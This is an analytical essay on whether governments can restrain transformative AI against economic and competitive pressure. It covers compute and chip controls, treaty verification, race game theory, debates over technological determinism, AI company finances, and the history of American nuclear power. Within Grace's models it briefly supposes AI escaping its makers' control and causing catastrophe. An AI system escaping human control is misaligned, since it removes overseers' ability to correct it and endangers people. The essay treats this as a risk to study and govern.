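# Can governments acting together restrain transformative AI against economic pressure? The evidence from past technology restrictions

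## The question and the terms it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Several companies are trying to build it. Some researchers want governments to slow or stop that work, because they think the risks include human extinction. A common reply is that governments could not do so even if they agreed to, because the profits are too large and any country that held back would let a rival get ahead. The strongest form of this reply is technological determinism, the view that physical constraints and incentives determine which technologies people build. Past cases can test this view, because governments have tried before to restrict technologies that companies and armies badly wanted.

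The question is older than today's AI companies. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy called for "relinquishment" of technologies too dangerous to defend against, drawing on the record of nuclear and biological arms control. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, returned to the idea in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), gathering cases in which someone delayed, dropped or never built a technology that looked promising at the time. He counted about 160 candidates but warned that many still needed much more analysis. Some have little to do with policy. For centuries, for example, nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills, apparently because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

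Maas argues that restraint is more common than it looks, because abandoned plans get less attention than new weapons. That is plausible, but the same obscurity makes it hard to find out why the plans were abandoned. Maas still does not expect AI to be an easy case. In the past, restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and produced nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Those conditions are weaker or missing for AI.

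Spending alone sets AI apart from most of the technologies on the list. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the industry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Past cases can still show what governments have managed and under what conditions, but not how likely they are to succeed with AI.

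### Four outcomes

People who argue about "stopping AI" often have different outcomes in mind. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) groups three together: slower research in general, a shift of effort from riskier work to safer work, and a halt to some kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, commented that the essay's examples were quite different from one another and that some hardly amounted to slowing AI.

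Restraint, in the broadest sense, is not developing or not using a technology that is feasible and that someone has reason to want. It can be a permanent ban, under which nobody ever builds the technology, or a delay, measured by the number of years it postpones the technology. Grace's example is the vaccine against strep A. The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide.

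A limit on use bans some uses of a technology without restricting its development. The 1977 convention on weather modification, for example, forbids hostile uses but allows peaceful cloud seeding. A slower pace delays each advance without stopping work or banning any use. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed something like this in 2026, which he called pacing.

Evidence for one of these outcomes is often poor evidence for another. A thirty-year delay shows that governments can sometimes hold back a valuable technology, but not whether a ban could last permanently. A ban that collapses after twenty years may still have been a very successful delay. Grace complains that people tend to treat any delay short of forever as no delay at all. The value of a delay depends on what people do with the extra time.

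Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a government needs largely the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI as to halt it, because in each case it must be able to see who is training which AI systems. Governments that accept much weaker assurance, such as liability law or companies' own safety reports, could manage with less infrastructure.

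### Which AI, and who wants it

The definition of transformative AI comes from the foundation Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* set the agricultural and industrial revolutions as the standard of comparison. Most readers took this to mean something far smaller than the foundation intended. To correct them, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. On his charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) puts even AI surveillance that permanently strengthened authoritarian governments against dissent far below this standard.

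No regulator can write a rule for "AI as important as the steam engine", so in practice rules apply to frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) and the companies that build it. A 2025 California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not forbid anyone to train a model. Because a fixed threshold becomes outdated as models improve, the law requires a yearly review of the definition from 2027.

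AI is also a dual-use technology. *Dual-use export controls*, a EUR-Lex summary of European Union law, applies the term to goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Writers on AI often extend it to anything that both helps and harms. In either sense, restricting the dangerous use tends to limit the useful one, and both civilian buyers and the armed forces want the technology. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) observes that companies currently seem to have the strongest motive and ability to build powerful AI in the United States. The government is also a customer, and in 2025 it made military AI awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

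### How companies make a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. At the start of training the weights are random and the output is gibberish. In pre-training, the developer's software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. It repeats this across a vast body of text. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by having it attempt problems and reinforcing what works. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do tasks.

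Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. The chips that OpenAI used for GPT-4 can do about 3×10^14 FLOP a second, and OpenAI ran around 25,000 of them for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time gives roughly 6×10^25 FLOP, which is an upper limit because chips never run at full speed for months. By Epoch AI's count, the largest training run with a known total is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. A 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to do the calculations in Grok 4's training run, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A speculative estimate in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest models of 2026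 at about 1.3×10^27 FLOP.

Training on this scale requires hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that draw as much power as a city. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. It also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

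Governments that want to control training can therefore target physical inputs, such as chips. The chip supply has several bottlenecks, which are inputs that a technology needs and that few suppliers can make, so that governments can control them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. Three firms make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that etch the finest features onto silicon. These bottlenecks don't cover the whole supply, because China's Huawei, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, has its chips made through a separate chain.

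Any agreement between rival states needs verification, the means by which each party checks that the others comply. Large data centres are hard to hide because their cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project has used satellite images and building permits to map 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. That is a large share for an outside group to find, but more than half remains unmapped. Photographs also cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one. Barnett wants devices on the chips or in the data centre that could distinguish the two, but says the existing devices are not yet robust enough to withstand a state determined to cheat.

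Once trained, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The weights of the best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive, and anyone who holds them can copy them. Training also leaves copies in many places, because developers spread the model across many chips and save it at intervals. Even if a company obeyed a government's order to delete a dangerous model, nobody could prove to a foreign government that no copy survived. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

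Once an AI model exists, then, a limit on its use is harder to enforce than a limit on development. But a stolen copy on one rack of machines can serve only a few customers, so whoever controls the big data centres can still influence how widely a model spreads through the economy. For dangers that need only one copy and one determined user, governments need to act before the model is trained.

Controls on compute also weaken over time, because better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a result that takes 5×10^26 FLOP today would take about 2×10^24 in five years, well below California's threshold.

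### Five questions for every case

A past restriction tells us something about AI only once these questions have answers:

1. Was the technology feasible at the time?
2. Who wanted it, and how much was it worth to them?
3. What did governments do?
4. How long did the restraint hold?
5. What would have happened without the policy?

The five questions resemble those behind AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone passed up a valuable technology, to study how much value they gave up and why. That project includes only restraint motivated by concern about harm to others. The five questions apply whatever the motive, because a government that restricts a technology purely to protect itself has still restricted it.

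The third question separates suppression, which is restraint that governments impose by law, inspection, denial of materials or penalties, from everything else that can keep a technology off the market. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Penicillin was feasible and very valuable, yet it went unused for those eleven years even though no government restricted it. Grace takes this as a sign that economic forces are weaker than people suppose, but it is not evidence that governments can resist those forces.

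The fifth question is the hardest, but an invented case shows why it cannot be skipped. Suppose that in 1970 forty governments sign a treaty against cargo submarines. By 2000 none of them has one, and diplomats cite the treaty as a model. But a cargo submarine would have cost three times as much per tonne as an ordinary ship, and no shipping company had ever asked for one, so there would have been none without the treaty either.

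Suppose instead that a mining company wanted to carry ore beneath the Arctic ice, expected to save $200 million a year by doing so, and cancelled its order for the first hull on the day the treaty took effect. In 1985 a shipyard in a country outside the treaty launches a similar vessel. The members' count is still zero, but this time the treaty is probably the reason. Then in 1990 a railway opens that moves the ore almost as cheaply. The railway is a substitute, another way to get most of a technology's benefit at a similar cost. From that year on the company gives up very little by obeying, so only the first twenty of the treaty's thirty years of perfect compliance would count as real restraint.

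Beliefs about a technology can reduce the economic pressure to build it, as a substitute can. Grace points out that nobody builds a machine to spread caviar on roads, and that an AI likely to destroy its makers would be just as useless to them. But this would deter the makers only if they believed the AI was likely to destroy them, and companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year evidently expect to profit.

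The opposite mistake is also common. Maas notes in the Verfassungsblog essay that when a state gives up a promising weapon because of the risk or a treaty, later observers tend to assume the weapon would never have worked. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule, so the best evidence is indirect: orders and programmes cancelled when the rule was introduced, what countries outside the rule did in the same years, and how quickly work resumed wherever a government lifted the rule.

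## Why competition might defeat any restriction

The race argument holds that each competitor must keep developing AI because its rivals will, even if they would all prefer to stop. It does not assume that anyone is reckless. A government could believe that AI is very dangerous, wish that nobody were building it, and still fund its development because it expects that a rival would otherwise be the only one to have it.

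The idea is older than the current AI companies. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) finds it in a 1993 paper written for NASA by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author. Vinge had already argued that accelerating progress would lead to machines more intelligent than people. In the 1993 paper, he added that the gains would be so large that people would stop at nothing to build them first. Fisher and Severini distinguish writers who consider such a transformation inevitable, as Vinge did, from those who consider it only likely, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If it is only likely, policy could still affect whether or when transformative AI arrives.

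### The determinist argument, step by step

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the fullest recent case for inevitability in *The future of AI is already written*, which they wrote for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy. (Matthew Barnett of Mechanize is not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*.) They think the choice between building AI agents that replace workers and building tools that help them is illusory, because someone will build the agents anyway. They base this on a four-step argument about technology in general.

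The first reason is that inventions appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines about a month apart. For AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that there wasn't enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 until about 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

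This is good evidence that one inventor cannot hold back a technology by declining to invent it. It is much weaker evidence about what governments can do, since none was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out everything people could have invented but didn't, like a drug made from Fleming's mould in the 1930s.

Isolated societies have also converged on similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigated farming, cities laid out on grids, currency, the number zero and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues count the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society will find sooner or later.

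The wheel is an awkward example for the argument from convergence. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never on carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of draught animals. Drago, who co-founded a start-up that builds AI to assist people, is unconvinced, because people can push carts and the Incas had llamas. A determinist could answer that not every society has to invent the cart, as long as societies without it lose to societies with it. But that answer relies entirely on competition, and the argument from convergence adds little to it.

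In the third step, Barnett and colleagues claim that bans fail when a technology gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but did not stop Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Above all, several countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit their spread, because no conventional weapon is nearly as powerful.

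Two well-known restrictions seem to contradict this, but the essay offers an explanation for each. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, which the essay says was easy because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams can do the same job for nearly the same price. Nobody has cloned a human being. The essay argues that the world has resisted cloning so far because it would take decades or even centuries to make a country more competitive, and it has been feasible for only about one generation.

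These explanations are reasonable, but the list of failed bans is weaker evidence than it looks. Catholic rulers wanted to control what people printed, so they were limiting the use of a technology, and Barnett and colleagues judge that limit by the growth of a religion. Technology got out despite the British law, but they don't estimate how many years the law held foreign manufacturers back. They also concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible" even for a technology of this kind, and deny only that humanity can forgo it entirely. A treaty that held back transformative AI for thirty years would be consistent with their claims.

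Finally, they present AI as the extreme case. Since a machine could in principle do any task, AI could raise productivity in almost every activity, and a country that refused it would quickly fall behind. AI that only assists people would not be a substitute, because the people would limit how much it could do. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, but a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

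If AI does what its owners want, the advantage could well be that large. But Barnett and colleagues do not discuss the supply of chips. A smuggler can carry a drawing of a loom in a coat pocket, and encryption software crosses borders over the internet, but the data centres that train frontier models are much harder to move or hide. Finished model weights are as easy to smuggle as the drawing, so past failures to restrict technology are a better guide to controlling existing models than to preventing new ones.

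### A race between two states

Game theory gives the race argument a precise form. Suppose that two states are each deciding whether to race towards transformative AI or to pace their work. The prize is worth 100. If both states make the same choice, they split it, and if only one races, it takes everything. There is also a risk of a catastrophe that costs each state an amount L. The chance of catastrophe is 0.10 if anyone races and 0.02 if both pace. The expected payoffs are then:

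- both pace: 50 − 0.02L for each state
- both race: 50 − 0.10L for each state
- only one races: 100 − 0.10L for the racer and −0.10L for the other

The numbers are invented, but they show how the best choice depends on the size of the catastrophe.

| What the states do | Payoffs if L = 500 | Payoffs if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 40 each | 30 each |
| Only one races | 50 for the racer, −50 for the other | 0 for the racer, −100 for the other |
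| Both race | 0 each | −50 each |

At L = 500 this is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Defection here means breaking an agreement, openly or secretly, to gain an advantage over those who keep it. If its rival paces, a state gets 50 by racing and 40 by pacing. If the rival races, the state gets 0 by racing and −50 by pacing. So both race and get 0, when each could have had 40 if both had paced.

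At L = 1,000, a lone racer gets 0, while each state gets 30 if both pace, so neither now wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping. The incentive changes at L = 625, where the extra 50 that a lone racer gains equals the expected loss from the added risk, 0.08 × 625. But mutual racing is also stable. Once one state is racing, the chance of catastrophe is 0.10 whether or not the other joins in, so joining raises the other's payoff by 50 however large L is. Two governments that both dread the catastrophe could still race if neither trusted the other, so each needs a way to check what the other is doing.

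Penalties can change the choice at L = 500. Their effect depends on the expected penalty, which is the penalty's size multiplied by the chance that a cheat incurs it. An expected penalty above 10 protects an existing agreement, because it reduces the lone racer's payoff from 50 to below 40. Once a race has begun, a state loses 50 by pacing against a racing rival, so only an expected penalty above 50 would make pacing its best choice. An expected penalty between 10 and 50 can therefore preserve an agreement but could not bring one about. If inspectors caught one cheat in five, the actual penalty would have to exceed 50 to protect an agreement and 250 to stop a race.

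The penalty for cheating could also be the end of the agreement. If the states face the same choice every year, a state that cheats gains 10 once, then loses 40 in every later year in which its rival races too. This threat fails if the winner of the first round gains a permanent lead, because its rival can no longer retaliate. The race argument is therefore stronger for a technology that might decide the contest at once.

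Beliefs about risk matter as much as the penalties. A government that thought racing raised the chance of catastrophe from 0.02 to only 0.03 would prefer to race against a pacing rival unless L were above 5,000. Two states with identical interests could fail to agree only because one state's scientific advisers were more sceptical about the risk.

A real competitor can also decide how careful to be while it races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of n teams has an ability to build AI, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

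The model has no treaty or regulator. Each team chooses the level of safety, s, that is best for it given what the others choose, and the result is called a Nash equilibrium. When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, s is μ/(en), capped at 1, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. With μ = 1 and the greatest enmity, e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams have half as much enmity, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears. Mergers and friendlier relations therefore reduce the risk in the model, though a real project would surely keep some.

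In this model, more information can make disaster more likely. With two teams at maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if each team learns its own ability, and it is also about 67% if both teams' abilities are public. When abilities are public, a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues seems to count against inspections, which are essential in the two-state game, because the harm in the model comes from knowing how close a rival is to winning. To keep an agreement, a state needs to know whether its rival is complying, which is different information. In practice, though, inspectors who count a rival's chips learn something about both. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust and that agreements might move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, but they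 do not model such an agreement.

### How much money depends on growth

The prize of 100 stands for something companies already measure in dollars. Chip sales are the clearest measure because they show what buyers are spending now. NVIDIA, the largest seller of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it, and net income was $65.3 billion. A rule that halved these data-centre sales would cost NVIDIA about $54 billion in revenue a quarter.

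Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, as summarised in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The revenue forecast assumes no data-centre computing sales to China, so Nvidia expects to keep growing even with one of the world's largest markets closed to it.

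The companies that build frontier models have also made large spending commitments. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the largest initial public offering on record. In November 2026, Anthropic and some of its shareholders sold 980 million shares for $81 billion, at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic had only $6.2 billion of debt, but its leases and other contracts committed it to $900 billion of future spending on computing, with $70 billion of that due within a year.

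Observers disagree about how much this affects the company. Ortutay calls Anthropic unprofitable under standard accounting rules and expects it to use up its cash quickly unless it can raise more. Mowshowitz (2026), who analyzes the October share filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls it profitable. He attributes a reported loss of about $80 billion to notes that investors would convert into shares, which the company had to revalue as its own value rose. He puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at a positive $3.9 billion and its cash on hand before the offering at $131 billion, almost twice the next year's commitments. Anthropic could apparently afford to wait several months, if its investors and competitors allowed it.

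Anthropic's valuation makes waiting harder. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate, so the offering price valued the company at about 22 times annual revenue. Investors pay that much only for growth. If growth eventually slows and they then pay five times revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of $300 billion a year just to be worth what the new shareholders paid. Mowshowitz described even the latest 45% rise in revenue over three months as "not good growth".

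A similar calculation gives a rough cost of delay. If investors require a return of 10% a year, delaying all of a company's future profits by one year reduces its value today by about 9%, or around $136 billion for a company valued at $1.5 trillion. This estimate assumes that every competitor waits too. A company that waits alone also loses customers to the others, and its payments for computing fall due whether or not it waits.

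This loss affects managers in several ways. Employees own shares and can now start selling them. A lower share price forces the company to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, and borrowing has already become more expensive as lenders worry about the sector's debts. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, wants them to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

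Anthropic has some protection against its shareholders. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) reports that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance their interests against the responsible development of AI. A special class of share also lets the founders largely run the company for as long as they stay. Even so, Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow its development alone. He also found that the company told prospective shareholders in the filing that it would lose to its rivals unless it managed to "close the loop", which means using AI to improve AI.

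High valuations affect legislators too. Once AI companies trade publicly, pension funds and ordinary savers own shares in them, and a law that slows AI can reduce those savings on the day it passes. The law's benefit is avoiding a catastrophe that might never have happened anyway, so voters will not notice it. *We Should Slow Down*, a blog post in favour of pacing, argues that if AI is as transformative as the companies expect, competition and debt will push them to make the change too fast, and that if it is not, the economy faces a major recession. The post concludes that only government can slow the companies down.

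But investment on this scale has not protected the industry from political opposition. Ortutay reports that newly elected Democrats in Congress were promising to crack down on the industry, and that Texas and Georgia, which had offered incentives for data centres, had just elected governors who vowed to stop new construction. Those are campaign promises, and the investment could still outweigh them once legislators start writing laws. Companies that favour caution also fear politicians. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing of a political backlash against its stance on safety, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

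An older forecast gave this kind of public reaction considerable weight. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten necessary steps, including a 70% chance that regulation would not derail the technology. They expected people to fear for their jobs as thinking machines became cheap, and governments to act on national security concerns.

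Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 30% estimate for regulation applied only to a world where AI was already well advanced, and it was a judgement not based on the record of past restrictions. Their final answer was 0.4%, and leaving out regulation would have raised it only to just under 0.6%, because they were far more doubtful about algorithms and the cost of computing. In the Mechanize essay, greater ability only strengthens the case for building AI, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected it to strengthen the demand for control as well, making regulation more likely as AI improves.

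### Whether AI is an arms race

In her essay on slowing AI, Grace doubts that AI has the structure of an arms race. She models an arms race as a game in which a side gives up one unit to build weapons and takes ten units from the other side if it has more weapons, so building is always the better choice. She then changes one rule, so that if anyone builds, everyone loses everything. Under that rule, neither side has a reason to build, even if the other might.

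Her third game is closer to what most people believe about AI. Building brings a 50% chance of destroying everything, and if the players survive, a lone builder still takes ten units from the other side. If the rival abstains, a player expects 0 from abstaining and −1 from building. If the rival builds, the player expects −10 from abstaining and −6 from building. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, as in the two-state game at L = 1,000. On this view, governments need reassurance that their rivals will abstain more than they need penalties.

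The outcome then depends on how dangerous governments think AI is. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys gave a 5–10% chance that AI would destroy humanity. A government that accepted the upper figure and counted the lives of its own citizens would surely put L far above 625, while one that dismissed the risk would treat AI as an ordinary arms race. Better evidence of danger could therefore provide some of the restraint that a treaty would, but it would have to convince every government capable of racing.

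Awareness of the danger has not been enough to stop companies. Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The investors bought the shares anyway. One reason may be that shareholders can lose only what they invested, while a disaster short of extinction would fall mostly on other people. Suppose two companies bear only 300 of a loss of 1,000. With the same odds as before, each gets 44 if both pace and 70 if it races alone. The companies face a prisoner's dilemma, even though governments that counted the whole loss would both prefer to pace. What companies do voluntarily is therefore a poor guide to what governments could agree on.

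Grace also challenges the assumption that a state must race once its rival does. She built a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, AI that escapes its makers' control has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the opponent puts all its effort into speed. Full investment in safety cuts a player's chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. The player still does best in the model by going as slowly as possible, which most people would not expect. This is because half of its safety work also makes the opponent's AI safer.

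The result depends heavily on that last assumption. A rival in a hurry might ignore the safety research or fail to understand it, an objection Grace raises through an imagined critic. She presents the models as rough and very sensitive to the numbers used. They do show that a rival's racing does not by itself settle whether to race. She adds that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining AI, China could get a mutual slowdown by proposing one.

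### Whether people can steer technology

Drago disputes the determinist view on different grounds, arguing that people have often changed the order in which technologies arrive. His main example is renewable energy. For a long time it could not compete with coal and oil, but governments and investors who worried about the climate paid for its development, and it now competes on cost. Barnett and colleagues treat substitutes as a lucky feature of the energy market. Drago replies that people created this substitute deliberately, and he wants them to do the same for AI by developing systems that assist workers and do well in narrow fields.

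The example shows that policy can weaken an economic incentive by creating an alternative. It does not show that governments can suppress a technology, since coal plants kept running during the decades it took solar power to become cheap. It is also unclear whether the same approach would work for AI. Drago's case for assistive AI rests partly on the poor performance of AI agents in 2025, and better agents would remove that advantage.

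Drago's other examples involve speeding technology up. The space race produced a Moon landing well ahead of any commercial demand. Google published the research behind today's language models, though it had a financial incentive to keep it secret, and OpenAI started as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return. If such choices brought AI forward by decades, as he believes, its timing was never fixed. But this evidence gives only limited support to the idea that governments can slow AI, because one determined group can speed up a technology, while slowing it requires nearly everyone capable of building it to refrain.

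Believing that transformative AI is inevitable may also add to the pressure. Fisher and Severini argue that people who are sure it is coming will compete to have it first, which makes its arrival more likely. Drago notes that Mechanize is recruiting engineers, and thinks nobody would need to recruit for something inevitable. Barnett and colleagues say that the remaining choice is whether to hasten the outcome or wait for others to bring it about, which would explain the recruiting. But this explanation assumes that people can still affect the date, which is what a policy of delay tries to do.

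Drago's most serious charge is that nothing could refute the determinist thesis. The Mechanize essay first claims that technologies appear almost as soon as they are possible, then narrows the claim to those with a decisive advantage. If people build a technology, that seems to confirm the advantage, but if they don't, a determinist can decide afterwards that the advantage was too small or too slow.

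A determinist could avoid this charge by stating the conditions in advance. The size and speed of the advantage would have to be measured by what companies and armies expected at the time, as shown by their budgets, orders and plans. The thesis would also need a time limit, because otherwise a ban of any length could be called a delay that has not ended yet. Barnett and colleagues consider one generation too short for cloning, but do not say how long would be enough. With a limit of fifty years, for instance, the thesis would be false if governments had kept a feasible technology out of use for that long while rivals urgently wanted it and had no substitute.

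## Nuclear power

A nuclear power station splits uranium atoms to boil water, and the steam drives a turbine that generates electricity. The United States once aimed to have 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, according to Poberejsky and Gex (2024). It now has 94 reactors, which supply about 20% of its electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). Growth also stalled in much of Western Europe, and Germany closed all its reactors.

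The stall in nuclear power looks like evidence that governments can resist economic pressure, because the technology worked and large companies wanted it. The Mechanize essay instead attributes the stall to cheap substitutes. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) argues that policy choices made American reactors expensive. The cause of the stall differs between countries and decades.

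### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

American utilities placed their last reactor order of that era in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 and more than half of all the reactors they ever ordered (Koomey and Hultman, 2011, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause…*). Nobody started building a new reactor between 1977 and 2013, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. But builders were still finishing older projects, and 87 reactors began operating between 1973 and 1987, according to the Congressional Research Service. As a result, the collapse in orders didn't show up in the number of working reactors for about ten years.

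Orders for new American reactors had almost stopped by March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and partly melted. Koomey and Hultman calculate that about 40% of reactor cancellations came before that year. Poberejsky and Gex argue that the accident turned the public against nuclear energy and halted the growth of the American fleet. The accident may well have prevented a recovery, but it did not cause the earlier drop in orders.

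They give more weight to demand. Until the early 1970s American electricity use grew by about 7% a year, doubling every ten years. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 growth fell to about 3%, a rate that takes 23 years to double use. Utilities had ordered plants for the faster growth and ended up with far too many. They normally want 15–20% more capacity than peak demand requires, but from 1975 to 1984 they had between 30% and 41% more. Interest rates also peaked at around 20%, and a 1978 law opened the market to independent producers, so investors rather than captive customers increasingly bore the risk of a failed project.

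Regulation may still have contributed to the early cancellations, because the rules were multiplying well before the accident. The number of federal guides on acceptable reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to figures Pielke takes from the energy analyst Charles Komanoff. A 1971 court decision on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland led to new requirements for 88 reactors that were already seeking permits, under construction or awaiting licences. Koomey and Hultman doubt that anyone will ever establish exactly how much each cause contributed.

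### What made reactors expensive

Much of the research on this question uses overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest to pay. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of reactors built worldwide. Costs rose far more in the United States than elsewhere. American reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

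Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, rejected both the measure and the conclusion. Reactors take years to build, so leaving out interest hides much of their cost. The French data also left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs. Adding those costs and the interest that the French utility reported raises the total for France's reactors from €73 billion to €106 billion. They also thought that small demonstration reactors from the 1950s were a poor guide to modern ones. Among the seven countries, they found falling costs in the modern era only in South Korea, where the figures were unaudited and came from the national utility.

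They also complained that the data were not public. The data can now be downloaded from *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where two of the paper's three authors worked. That does not answer the objection about auditing. Both sides agree that cost trends differed greatly between countries, as Pielke's figures also suggest.

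| Country | Overnight cost per kilowatt, earlier plants | Later plants |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about $1,000 (1960s) | up to nearly $11,000 (finished after Three Mile Island) |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 (begun by the late 1970s, after the first imported reactors) | $2,200–5,700 (begun from the 1980s to 2004) |
| South Korea | about $3,500 (begun 1972) | $1,690 (begun 1997); $1,762–2,061 (begun 2008–2013) |
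| China | about $5,180 (begun 1987) | about $1,300 (most recent) |

The Asian figures may be unreliable because independent auditors have checked few of them. Construction times are easier to verify, since outsiders can see when a reactor starts up, and they follow the same pattern. China, Japan and South Korea have all built faster than the global median since 1990. France typically took 65 to 90 months to build each reactor in its main series of the late 1970s and early 1980s, while many American projects of that period took 150 to 200 months.

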